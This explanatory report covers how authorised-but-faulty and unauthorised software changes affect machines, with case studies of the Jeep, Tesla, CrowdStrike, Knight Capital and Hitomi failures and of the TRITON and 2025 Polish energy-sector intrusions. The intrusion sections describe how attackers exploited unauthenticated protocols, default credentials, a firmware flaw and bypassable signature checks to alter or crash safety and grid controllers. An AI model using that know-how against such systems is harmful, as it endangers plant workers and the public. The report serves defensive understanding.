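# Unauthorised software and unverified updates in autonomous machines

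## What does it mean to load software into a machine?

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out without a person directing each step. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars, factory arms and the controllers that open and close valves in a chemical plant. An AI agent, a program built around a language model that operates other software on a user's behalf, is another. In all of them, a computer turns inputs into actions by following the instructions in its memory. Loading software means writing new instructions into that memory, or new numbers for the existing instructions to use. This changes how the machine behaves without changing its motors, brakes or sensors.

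Manufacturers routinely load new software into machines to fix faults, close security holes and add functions. Arm's *Security Risk Assessment*, part of the chip designer's specification for firmware updates, describes an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution". Remote code execution means running one's own instructions on somebody else's machine from a distance, and it is close to the worst thing an intruder can achieve. An update does this with permission, but the channel that delivers a repair to ten thousand vehicles can deliver malicious or accidentally faulty software just as quickly.

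Unauthorised software is code, settings or model weights (the numbers a machine-learning model has learned) that someone loads without permission from whoever is entitled to give it. An unverified update is a permitted change whose origin, contents or behaviour nobody adequately checked.

### The layers and where they sit

A robot's software is more like a collection of separate programs, often from different suppliers, than a single program. In *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in final form in 2018, Regenscheid (2017) notes that a single computer system may contain tens or hundreds of small processors, each with programmable firmware. Even some fans and power supplies have their own. The guidelines cover personal computers, servers and network equipment, but a robot contains the same kinds of parts,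 as well as motor drives and laser scanners.

| Layer | What it does in a warehouse robot | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up code | Runs first at power-on and loads the rest | First stage in read-only memory, later stages in flash |
| Firmware | Runs single parts, such as a motor drive or the battery | Flash memory inside each part |
| Operating system | Shares the processor, memory and network among programs | Flash or a solid-state drive |
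| Control program | Plans the route and commands the wheels | Flash or a solid-state drive |
| Settings | Fix the speed limit, the stopping zone and the map | A small file or table in flash |
| Model weights | Let a neural network tell a pallet from a person | A large file on the drive |
| Learning algorithm | Adjusts the weights in the light of new data | The robot's drive or the maker's servers |

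How long a software change lasts depends on the kind of memory that holds it. Read-only memory is written at the factory and cannot be updated. Updates go into flash memory because programs can rewrite it and it keeps its contents without power, so a change there survives a restart. Most processors run their programs from a copy in working memory, which loses everything when the power goes off. A change made only in working memory alters the machine's behaviour at once but disappears at the next restart, along with much of the evidence.

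NIST defines firmware as software stored in a component's nonvolatile memory, so it survives a loss of power. Many devices never get a firmware update. This is a security problem because any flaw found in the firmware remains for as long as the device is used.

Unlike the other layers, weights are numbers rather than instructions. An engineer can read a control program line by line and form a view of what it will do, but reading a few million weights tells her very little. Replacing the learning algorithm may change nothing at first, but it changes how the machine later adjusts its weights, which matters for machines that keep learning after approval.

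### One number in a warehouse robot

Changing a machine's settings can change how it behaves. For example, a warehouse robot might carry pallets at up to 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. Its control program reads this limit from a settings file, so the warehouse's technicians can adjust it without touching the code. The brakes slow the robot by 2 m/s every second.

How far does the robot travel once the brakes come on? From a speed *v*, with a steady deceleration *a*, it needs *v/a* seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is *v/2*. Multiplying the two gives the braking distance:

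d = v² / (2a)

At 1.5 m/s, the braking distance is 2.25 divided by 4, or about 0.56 m. If someone changes the speed setting to 3 m/s, the distance becomes 9 divided by 4, or 2.25 m. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, with no change to the code.

Warehouse engineers use the same square law to reduce impact energy. SEW-Eurodrive's *Speed cams*, documentation for the cranes that serve storage aisles, explains that cutting the maximum speed at the aisle ends to 70% halves the energy that the end buffers must absorb. This lower limit is also set in a configuration menu.

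The formula counts only the distance travelled after the brakes engage, but the robot has to detect the obstacle first. Fraunhofer's *User Manual SSMPlugin* (2022), written for software that calculates safe distances around robot arms, includes the safety sensor's reaction time in the sum. It also warns that braking distance depends heavily on payload as well as speed, so *a* is not really constant. If the warehouse robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, it needs 0.86 m to stop from 1.5 m/s and 2.85 m from 3 m/s. If its scanner triggers a stop when a person is one metre ahead, the slower robot halts 14 cm short of the person. The faster one hits the person at about 2.7 m/s.

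Speed also affects perception. A robot whose camera takes ten pictures a second gets one every 15 cm of travel at the old speed limit and one every 30 cm at the new one. Xu, Zhang and Bao (2021), in *Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps*, treat a conflict between a robot's velocity and the frame rate of its image recognition as a distinct risk, found in robots but not in ordinary connected devices.

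Real warehouse robots have some defence against this. According to its manufacturer, MiR (2024), the MiR250 has a top speed of 2.0 m/s with a full load of 250 kg, so 3 m/s is beyond it. The robot's user guide (MiR, 2020) lists overspeed avoidance as part of the safety system, which MiR describes as responsible for slowing or stopping the robot when people are at risk. On a robot built like this, a raised limit in the ordinary settings may run into a separate check in the safety controller, a computer dedicated to bringing equipment to a safe state when something goes wrong. The check helps only if nobody has changed the safety controller as well.

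Regenscheid uses the term "critical data" for settings that persist when the power is off and change what the device does. Firmware can require changes to arrive through a proper interface and can reject invalid values, such as a negative speed. It cannot easily reject a change that is, in Regenscheid's phrase, "well-formed, but incorrect", such as a speed of three metres per second when that is the wrong setting for the machine.

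### The ways in

The most direct way to load software into a machine is through a service port. Technicians use these ports to diagnose faults and install software, but anyone standing next to the robot can use them too if they don't require credentials. *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) gives security testers a checklist that includes opening every unlocked door on the robot and looking for ports inside. Unplugging a component can expose more ports. The internal network of the UR3, an industrial arm from Universal Robots, required no login, so anyone who connected to it could command the arm.

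Karachristou and Clark, in *Impact of security on safety*, analyse a welding cell in which a person and a robot arm share the job. A USB device that poses as a keyboard can type commands into such a robot or alter its settings. They also list accidental misconfiguration by an operator as a threat, so a wrong number can get into the settings file without an attacker.

Many industrial machines receive their programs from an engineering workstation, the computer a technician uses to write the control program and send it to the controller. An intruder who takes over the workstation gains its access to every controller it serves.

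Over-the-air updates need nobody on site. The maker or the fleet's operator sends the new software through a wireless network, and a program already on the machine installs it. The machine's security therefore depends heavily on that program. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues cite the security researchers Cerrudo and Apa, who found that it was possible to skip the signature check on Nao and Pepper, two humanoid robots from SoftBank Robotics, and install firmware that the maker had never signed.

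Developers often download a trained model's weights from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone may post a model, and copy them into the product. Some machines now download software themselves. An AI agent with command-line access, for example, can download and install a software package in the middle of a task without a person choosing it.

### Permission and checking are separate questions

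Whether someone was allowed to change a machine is a separate question from whether anyone checked the change.

A software change can be both authorised and verified. For example, a warehouse owner receives a new release from the robot's maker, and the robot confirms where the file came from. The owner then tries the release on one robot in an empty aisle and measures the stopping distance before approving it for the rest.

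A person can be authorised to load software that nobody has checked. Robot developers build much of their software from shared packages on the Robot Operating System (ROS), which, despite its name, is a set of libraries and a public collection of code. When Xu and colleagues studied the collection, it held about 3,100 packages, and the platform did not inspect submissions for security. They published malicious packages there and used them to compromise a physical robot. A developer who installs such a package on her own robot is authorised to do so, but nobody will have checked it unless she examines it herself.

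The reverse case is a checked change made without permission, such as reinstalling an old version. Suppose the maker tested, signed and released version 4 of its firmware, then found a security hole in it and issued version 5. An attacker who reinstalls version 4 passes the test of origin because the file really did come from the maker. But the owner never agreed to the change, and it reopens the hole. To guard against this, Regenscheid describes version checks and a special procedure for returning to an earlier version, which might require somebody to be physically present.

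In a plain break-in, someone changes a machine's software without permission and nothing checks the change. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes a demonstration on an industrial transport robot closely related to the one in the example above. The robot ran its own WiFi hotspot with a default password. An attacker could use the hotspot to reach the safety controller, download its program, alter it and load it back. The altered robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The same method could disable the emergency stop. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw.

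Regenscheid makes a similar distinction between an *authentic* update, whose source and integrity the device can verify, and an *authorised* one, which somebody has permission to install. The manufacturer is usually responsible for authenticity and the owner for authorisation. This report uses "checking" more broadly than authenticity, to include what the software does once it runs. An authentic file can still make the robot drive into a shelf. Passwords, keys and locked cabinets control who can install software, but testing is needed to catch a bad update that everybody approved.

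### Hashes, keys and signatures

Checking where a file came from relies on two pieces of mathematics. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The functions in the Secure Hash Standard, which NIST publishes, produce fingerprints of 160 to 512 bits. Any change to the file, even of a single bit, will almost certainly produce a different fingerprint, and a sound hash function makes it practically impossible to construct two different files with the same one. (The 160-bit function, SHA-1, no longer meets that test: researchers produced such a pair in 2017.)

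A hash check alone shows that a file matches a fingerprint, but not who made either. If the robot downloads the update and the fingerprint from the same website, an attacker who controls the site can replace both with a matching pair.

A digital signature closes that gap with a pair of keys, which are mathematically linked large numbers. The maker keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the procedure. The maker computes the hash of the update, feeds it and the private key into a signing algorithm to produce the signature, and sends the signature with the file. The robot computes the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash. If anyone altered the file on the way, the hash differs and the test fails. An attacker cannot make a valid signature for the altered file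 without the private key.

According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. Both assurances depend on how people handle the keys. A thief who copies the private key can sign any file, and every robot will accept it. The public key need not be secret, but it does need protection, because an attacker who replaces it with his own can make the robot accept his files and reject the maker's. Regenscheid therefore calls for keeping the public key and the checking code in protected storage. Secure boot builds a machine's whole start-up sequence on this protected key and code.

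Suppose the maker has signed the warehouse robot's control program and the robot checks the signature every morning. Someone changes the speed limit from 1.5 to 3. The program's hash is unchanged and the signature is still valid, because the speed limit was not in the signed file. A designer could put the limit inside the signed program, or make the robot require a signature for each change of setting. Regenscheid mentions such cryptographic checks for sensitive settings but concedes that strong protection is sometimes hard to build, since operating systems and drivers rely on being able to write to those settings. The warehouse also has reason to object, because its technicians want to lower the limit in a crowded aisle this afternoon without asking the maker to sign the change.

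## What happens when an approved update is wrong?

Companies and public agencies have documented in detail five failures that followed a software change: a hybrid car that lost power, a driver-assistance system that braked for no reason, a security program that crashed millions of computers, a trading system that flooded the stock market with unwanted orders, and a satellite that spun until it broke apart. In every case, the people who changed the software had permission to do so.

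### A telematics update that cut a Jeep's power

The Jeep Wrangler 4xe is a plug-in hybrid, with a petrol engine and an electric motor. A computer called the hybrid control processor manages its propulsion. A separate computer, the telematics box module, connects the car to the maker's servers and the owner's phone over the mobile network.

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep sent out an over-the-air update for the telematics software in Uconnect, its infotainment system. According to Bell (2025), in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*, owners installed it by clicking on a pop-up message and soon went on internet forums to describe sudden losses of power. Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* reports that for some owners, the power cut out, the dashboard filled with warning lights, and a message told them to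 shift into park. The car then would not go back into drive.

Slashdot's *Software Update Bricks Some Jeep 4xe Hybrids Over the Weekend* quotes an Ars Technica report that the failure seemed to happen while driving. The update did not appear to disable cars immediately, so a test that installed it, restarted the car and checked for error messages could have missed the fault.

In a defect notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, Stellantis's subsidiary FCA US, which made the car, outlined how a fault in the communications unit could affect drive power. According to the notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the update could leave communication between the telematics box and the hybrid control processor incomplete. This could make the processor reset, which means that it stops its program and restarts it from the beginning. If that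 happens on the road, the car may lose drive power without warning.

The two computers are connected for convenience. The Autopian's *Jeep Recalls 24,238 Wranglers After Bricking Them With An OTA Update* lists the features that depend on the link: starting the car from a phone app, navigation that accounts for the remaining electric range, and vehicle health reports. Each feature needs to receive data from the propulsion side or send commands to it.

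FCA US has not explained why an incomplete message would cause a reset. One guess is that a watchdog timer triggered it. This circuit, common in such computers, restarts the processor when its program stops responding. A program may stop responding while it waits for the rest of a message that never arrives. Restarting is a sensible way to fix a frozen desktop computer, but in a moving car it interrupts the drive. Whatever the cause, a more fault-tolerant design would have let the Jeep ignore the bad messages and keep driving without the phone app.

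FCA US already had reason to worry about how its hybrid control processors handled messages from other parts. In early September 2025, the trade publication WardsAuto reports, it recalled nearly 92,000 plug-in Jeep Grand Cherokees for a software error that could cut their drive power. FCA US's *Important Safety Recall*, a letter to the owners, explains that the processor could misinterpret a signal from the battery's control module. That recall involved a different model and a different fault, but in both cars a problem with an incoming message could cut drive power.

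The company reacted to the October failure within a day. On Saturday a Jeep representative urged members of an owners' forum not to install the update. That evening, according to Bell, Jeep sent out a second update that restored the previous version automatically, with no pop-up to click. To receive it, the car had to be switched on somewhere with good mobile coverage, and Jeep advised owners to leave it on for at least ten minutes. Some dealers, meanwhile, did not know that an update had caused the breakdowns in cars brought to their workshops.

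NHTSA told FCA US by phone the following Tuesday, 14 October, that it had received more than 200 complaints. Canada's transport department had received seven. FCA US opened a formal investigation the same day, decided on 16 October that a safety defect existed, and reported it to NHTSA on 17 October. It used its update records to identify 24,238 affected vehicles in the United States, from model years 2023 to 2025. The Autopian reports an estimated 1,707 more in Canada. FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries.

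Hurd (2025) points out in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* that restoring the old software cured the symptom, and it was safe because the update had not repaired anything critical. A permanent repair took much longer. NHTSA's *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025), the regulator's reply to the company, required an amended report describing the remedy. FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025) told dealers to stop selling the affected cars in the meantime. A copy of the regulator's data from 20 May 2026, headed *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update*, still listed the remedy as under development seven months after the recall.

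FCA US left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so outsiders cannot tell which check was missing. Its testers may have overlooked the fault, or they may never have had a chance to find it. Given how quickly complaints arrived, a few days of ordinary driving in updated cars would probably have exposed it.

The Jeep's driver could steer towards the side of the road, but a driverless vehicle with the same fault would need working software to do so.

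### A driver-assistance release that braked for nothing

Tesla's faulty release of October 2021 also broke the communication between two parts of a car, but it made the car brake. The company sent firmware version 2021.36.5.2 late on Saturday 23 October to a limited group of owners testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software. By the next morning, they were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking.

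Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes how the fault arose. When a parked Tesla monitors its surroundings in Sentry Mode, or waits to be called in Summon Standby Mode, one of its two onboard chips sleeps to save power. With the new firmware, the chips could lose contact as the car woke up. The neural networks that process video on the affected chip then ran less consistently than they should have. They could produce negative velocities for nearby vehicles, and the emergency braking system acted on those values.

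A wrong velocity matters because the time left before a collision is the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Suppose a Tesla is 30 m behind another car and both are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The gap is not closing, so the Tesla has no need to brake. If the software wrongly reads the car in front as moving backwards at 5 m/s, the gap appears to be closing at 30 m/s and a crash seems one second away. The Tesla then brakes as designed, even though there is no danger, and the driver behind may run into it.

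Tesla cancelled the release on cars that had not yet installed it. It switched off collision warnings and emergency braking on the others, returned them to an earlier version, or did both. Cars with emergency braking switched off could no longer brake automatically for a real obstacle. By Sunday evening engineers had found the cause and could reproduce the fault at will. They tested a corrected version overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning.

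Tesla's final count was 11,728 vehicles, up from 11,704 in its first filing on 29 October. The company received 39 customer reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries.

The company does not explain what its tests missed. But engineers could reproduce the fault at will within a day, so a test could have caught it if testers had woken the car from Sentry Mode and then driven it near other vehicles. Testing the same firmware in a car started normally might not have revealed the fault.

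### Data files that skipped the checks for code

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access stops the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates Falcon's code through new versions called sensor releases. Between releases, it sends out small content files that specify new attack patterns for the existing code to detect.

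CrowdStrike handled the two kinds of update very differently. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, sensor releases went through several rounds of automated testing, then a staged rollout that began on CrowdStrike's own machines. Content files had to pass the Content Validator, a program that compares each file with a written definition of what it may contain. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) calls this content "configuration data" and correctly distinguishes it from code, but it still crashed computers.

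The fault dates from February 2024, when CrowdStrike's sensor version 7.11 began detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition for this feature specified 21 input values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch for five months because the early content files had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the code never tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there.

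On 19 July 2024 the company released a file with a real matching rule in the 21st position. The validator passed it because the definition allowed 21 values. On each computer that received the file, the sensor looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20, read past the end of the list, and treated whatever it found there as a memory address. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

Falcon starts early in the boot sequence to catch malicious software that also starts early. Many computers therefore crashed again each time they restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were caught in such loops. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its preliminary review, but a computer that crashes during start-up may never download the correction. Technicians had to delete the file from many machines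 by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of sensors were back online.

Any of several missing checks could have prevented this. A bounds check, which compares a position with the length of the list before reading from it, would have prevented the crash even with the faulty file in place. CrowdStrike added one on 25 July. Loading the new file into a real sensor before release would have crashed a test machine instead of a customer's. Microsoft's certification did not help because it tests each sensor release with the content files that exist at the time, and CrowdStrike wrote the faulty file months after the sensor release. The company now tests every new content file and releases it in stages, and customers can choose when and where to accept it.

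An update to a table of numbers did even more lasting damage to Hitomi, an X-ray observatory that Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched in February 2016. In orbit, the satellite extended a long boom carrying some of its instruments, which changed the distribution of its mass. Controllers therefore uploaded new values on 28 February for the program that fires its thrusters. According to JAXA's investigation, the values were wrong and nobody had properly verified them before the upload.

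For almost four weeks this had no effect, because Hitomi normally turned itself with reaction wheels (heavy wheels inside the satellite that turn its body one way when they speed up the other way). On 26 March, its attitude control system wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating by about 21.7 degrees an hour. The system used the wheels to counter this, which made the satellite start rotating. When the wheels could not control the satellite, it switched to an emergency mode that used the thrusters. Because their control program contained the wrong values, the thrusters sped up the spin until the solar panels and the boom broke off. JAXA stopped trying to recover the satellite on 28 April.

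The thruster table was the kind of setting Regenscheid has in mind when he warns of changes that are well-formed but incorrect. Simulating the satellite's emergency mode with the new numbers should have shown it spinning faster. Ordinary operation could not reveal the error because the thrusters were idle. Similarly, if an update damages a warehouse robot's emergency stop, weeks of normal work may pass before anyone finds out.

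### One server out of eight

Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order.

The servers ran a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. Its code still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would not stop sending orders if anything switched it on again.

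Seven years later, Knight wrote new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its programmers marked the relevant orders by reusing the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A server with the new code sent flagged orders to the new programme, but a server without it started Power Peg instead.

Over several days from 27 July, technicians copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to review the installation, and nobody reviewed it. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, while handling just 212 customer orders, Knight's router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

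Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started Power Peg as well. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

A robot fleet can end up running two software versions if one robot is out of wireless range during an update. Suppose the fleet's server marks busy aisles with the number 3, which means "people present, go slowly" in the new version but meant "aisle clear" in the old one. The robot that missed the update will drive through busy aisles at full speed. This can happen even if both versions passed every test. To prevent it, the server could check which version each robot is running before it sends the new codes,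 or the programmers could avoid giving an old code a new meaning.

### Hidden weaknesses and the changes that expose them

In all five cases, the machine seemed to work until a particular condition arose. Sometimes the weakness had been there for years and the update only exposed it.

| Case | Weakness | What exposed it | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep | The processor could reset after incomplete communication | An update to the telematics box | Unknown |
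| Tesla | Two chips could lose contact on waking | Use of the car after Sentry or Summon Standby Mode | Hours |
| CrowdStrike | The code supplied 20 values where the definition promised 21 | The first file with a real rule for the 21st | Five months |
| Knight Capital | An old function no longer had a working counter | A reused flag on a server without the new code | Seven years |
| Hitomi | The thruster values were wrong | The switch to emergency mode | Almost four weeks |

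The most frequent cause is a mismatch between components. CrowdStrike's definition did not match the code that supplied 20 values, but each was internally consistent, so testing them separately could not reveal the error. The Jeep and Tesla faults also arose where two computers exchanged data. A modern robot contains dozens of such connections, often between parts from different suppliers, so its maker has to test the combination that will run.

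When an update is installed on only some machines, machines that are supposed to be identical run different software. Knight's new code worked on the servers that had it. Its managers needed a list of the version running on each server, and a rule against sending the new kind of order until all eight matched.

The CrowdStrike and JAXA failures both involved data, which organisations tend to check less strictly than code. One practical reason is that security companies must respond to new attacks within hours, and satellite controllers have to adjust settings as a mission proceeds. But a wrong value can crash a computer or fire a thruster the wrong way. Organisations should decide how strictly to check a file based on what it can make the machine do. By that standard, a change to a robot's speed limit or model weights deserves at least as much testing as a change to its control program.

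Releasing an update to everyone at once spreads any fault it contains to more machines before anyone can react. Tesla released its update to a limited group first and stopped it at fewer than 12,000 cars. CrowdStrike withdrew its file much faster, in 78 minutes, but the file still affected more than 8 million computers. FCA US has not explained how it scheduled the Jeep update. If it began with a small group, it did not wait long enough for that group's complaints before updating the rest.

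Knight's case shows that software can be installed gradually and still be released all at once. The firm copied its code to the servers over several days, but the flagged orders that set off the fault first arrived on the morning of 1 August and reached all eight servers. The earlier days of installation therefore did not test how the servers would handle those orders.

Going back to the previous version is the usual remedy, and it worked for the Jeeps, but it depends on conditions that the other cases did not always meet. The machine must still be able to receive the old software, which many of CrowdStrike's customers' computers could not do. The old version must also work with everything around it, and at Knight the old code processed the new orders incorrectly. Hitomi's controllers could have replaced the wrong table with a correct one at any time in the four weeks before the satellite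 broke apart, but not afterwards.

### Why there is no failure rate

These cases do not show how often updates go wrong, because they include only some of the faulty updates and do not give the total number sent. Carmakers must report safety defects to the regulator, but they file no recall report when an update works. The Autopian describes faulty over-the-air updates as "more common than they should be" and mentions others at Rivian, Lucid and Audi. Those examples show that the problem extends beyond Jeep, but judging whether it is common would require knowing how many updates those companies sent.

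The known failures are also an unrepresentative sample. Investigators write long reports about a lost satellite or a $460 million loss, but if an update makes a warehouse robot stop too often, the owner may complain to the maker and the public will never hear of it. So these five cases don't show how common each cause is among faulty updates in general.

Complaints do not measure how many cars in a release have a fault. Tesla estimated that all 11,728 cars had the defect, yet it received 39 reports, about one for every 300 cars. FCA US also estimated that 100% of its recalled vehicles had the defect. By 15 October, it had 235 customer, field and service records that might relate to the fault, fewer than one for every 100 cars recalled in the United States and Canada. Some drivers may never have met the conditions that trigger the fault, and others may not have reported it. A maker that tries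 an update on 50 cars and receives no complaints has therefore learned very little about whether the update has a fault like Tesla's.

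## What can someone do by loading their own code into a machine?

An intruder who loads their own code into a machine can decide what that code does and when it runs. Unlike the engineers behind the Jeep and CrowdStrike failures, the intruder may want the machine to stop working. In 2017, intruders altered the software of safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. In December 2025, others loaded broken firmware into controllers at Polish wind and solar farms. Investigators have reported no injuries from either attack. The evidence on robots comes from researchers, who have made an industrial arm stray from its path and found ways to take over walking robots.

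### TRITON: an intruder's code in a safety controller

TRITON was malware that targeted the Triconex Tricon, a Schneider Electric safety controller, at a chemical plant. The plant's safety controllers are separate from the controllers that run the process. Intruders used TRITON in June and August 2017, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

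The intruders began in the company's office network and worked their way towards the safety system. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, cite a finding by the security company Mandiant that this took at least a year. They also fault the plant for not properly separating its safety network from the rest of its network.

Once the intruders controlled a computer on the safety network, little prevented them from loading their own code into the controllers. Engineers load programs into a Tricon controller through a network protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports that this protocol required no authentication. The controller therefore could not distinguish the maker's programming software from the intruders' imitation of it. An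 owner could limit which network addresses the controller accepted, but that would not stop someone using the engineers' own computer.

The remaining barrier was a physical key. It turns a switch on the controller between positions that include RUN, for normal operation, and PROGRAM, for loading new programs. TRITON arrived as a new program, so it could get in only while the switch was at PROGRAM. *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government security advisory from ICS-CERT, confirms this. Schneider Electric tells owners never to leave a controller in the PROGRAM position. Jeffries and colleagues blame poor security practices at the plant for leaving the controllers open to programming.

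Once loaded, the new program exploited a flaw in the firmware. An ordinary program on a Tricon cannot write to the part of memory where the firmware runs. But one of the firmware's functions would copy data to an address that the program supplied, without checking the address. TRITON used this function to gain full privileges and add code to the running firmware.

The added code took over handling one of the protocol's existing commands. Any device on the safety network could then send a specially formed message to read the controller's memory, change it or run code in it. The key switch no longer protected the controller because the added code never checked the switch's position. Turning it back to RUN would have stopped the plant's engineers from loading programs, but the intruders could still have changed the controller while it was in full operation.

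The Tricon has a built-in check for altered firmware. It compares the running firmware with the permanent copy, and the controller reports a fault if they differ. MITRE ATT&CK's *Triton* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, records that TRITON disabled this check. The check was part of the firmware it protected, so code with full privileges could switch it off.

TRITON changed the firmware only in working memory, so a full reset removes the intruders' code by reloading the permanent copy. The reset doesn't fix the flaw or secure the network, so an intruder who is still on the network can load the code again the next time somebody turns the key to PROGRAM.

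### Why the plant shut down

The TRITON malware was detected because it disrupted the plant. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that the malware caused a fault, and that the safety system responded with two emergency shutdowns. The FBI blames bugs in the malware. CISA's tests suggest that such faults could happen easily. When the malware made more than one attempt to write its program, at least one of the controller's main processors faulted. Engineers design safety controllers to fail in a predictable way, and at this plant that meant stopping the process.

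Nobody recognised the first shutdown as an attack. The plant's usual safety-system support missed the security problem, and the plant called in security specialists only after repeated failures. By then the intruders had returned with malware customised for the plant's controllers. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the malware copied itself from one Triconex device to others within hours. The FBI says that even after the August shutdown exposed the intruders, they broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

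The plant lost production and money, but the attack caused no physical damage. It is harder to say how close the plant came to disaster. Disabling a safety controller does not by itself cause an explosion, just as Hitomi's wrong thruster table did nothing until the emergency mode used it. The plant must also enter a dangerous state, either by chance or because someone uses the ordinary controllers to put it there. CISA thought it very likely that the intruders had another tool for doing this, but none had been found as of its 2019 analysis.

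CISA also tested a version of the malware with its known bugs corrected, and this version could run any code on a Tricon. The test showed that an intruder could control the safety controller, but not that these intruders could have caused an accident at this plant, which would also have depended on protections without software, such as pressure relief valves. The indictment accuses them of designing TRITON to make damage and injury possible.

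Malicious code has probably damaged industrial equipment in at least one other case. Jeffries and colleagues cite public reporting that Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's nuclear programme by changing the code that controlled its centrifuges.

TRITON worked only on certain firmware versions of one Tricon model. Schneider Electric released a version without the flaw in June 2018, but almost four years later the FBI warned that vulnerable older controllers were still in use. It also warned that somebody could design a similar attack on safety controllers from other makers.

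### Broken firmware at Polish wind and solar farms

The attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 was cruder than TRITON. The intruders needed only firmware broken enough to stop the controllers, rather than code that worked inside them.

CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from one of Poland's national computer-security teams, lists at least 30 wind and solar farms among the targets. The intruders attacked the substations that connect the farms to the grid. These substations typically have no staff on site, and each has a remote terminal unit, a controller that lets the grid operator monitor and command the site from a distance.

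Every affected farm had a firewall that accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. CERT Polska could not establish exactly how the intruders got past the firewalls, because the intruders wiped them on the day of the attack. It notes that companies in this industry often reuse accounts and passwords across many sites, so a single stolen password could have given the intruders access to several farms.

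Most of the farms used Hitachi's RTU560 as their remote terminal unit. The intruders logged in through a built-in account that still had its factory credentials and had permission to replace the firmware. They uploaded a firmware file with a block of invalid bytes where the program begins. The processor repeatedly crashed on those bytes and restarted. As with CrowdStrike's crashed computers, a repair sent over the network might never reach the units.

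The corrupted file was labelled as a firmware version that none of the farms used. CERT Polska infers that the intruders probably obtained the file elsewhere, which suggests some preparation.

A signature check should have rejected the altered file. Hitachi introduced one in firmware version 13.2.1, but owners had to switch it on. CERT Polska lists four firmware versions on the affected controllers. Only one was recent enough to include the check, and nobody had enabled it. Even if it had been enabled, the check might not have stopped the file, because a known flaw let intruders bypass it until Hitachi fixed the flaw in version 13.7.7.

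At some farms the intruders did similar damage without loading any firmware. They logged in to remote terminal units from another maker, Mikronika, and ran a command to delete all the files. In two cases they deleted essential files from protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. Like a safety controller, a relay matters most when something else goes wrong. Checking new firmware would not have prevented any of these deletions.

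At several farms the intruders also wrecked the computers that display the state of the substation, using an administrator password that the installers had set during deployment. A simple precaution, having a different password, kept other computers undamaged. The intruders tried to crack those passwords and failed.

The intruders destroyed the means of supervising the farms' equipment, so the grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms went on generating electricity. CERT Polska believes that the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation too. It adds that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time.

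The attack shows that intruders can disable controllers at dozens of sites in a day, partly using automation. It does not show whether they could have used the same controllers to damage a transformer or a turbine. That would have required firmware that kept working and gave harmful commands, which is much harder to write than firmware that crashes.

### A turbine stopped without new code

On the same morning, the intruders shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment at a heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 residents. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they switched Siemens controllers to STOP, a built-in mode, and set a password that prevented staff from restarting them. The report describes no new firmware in the plant's main controllers.

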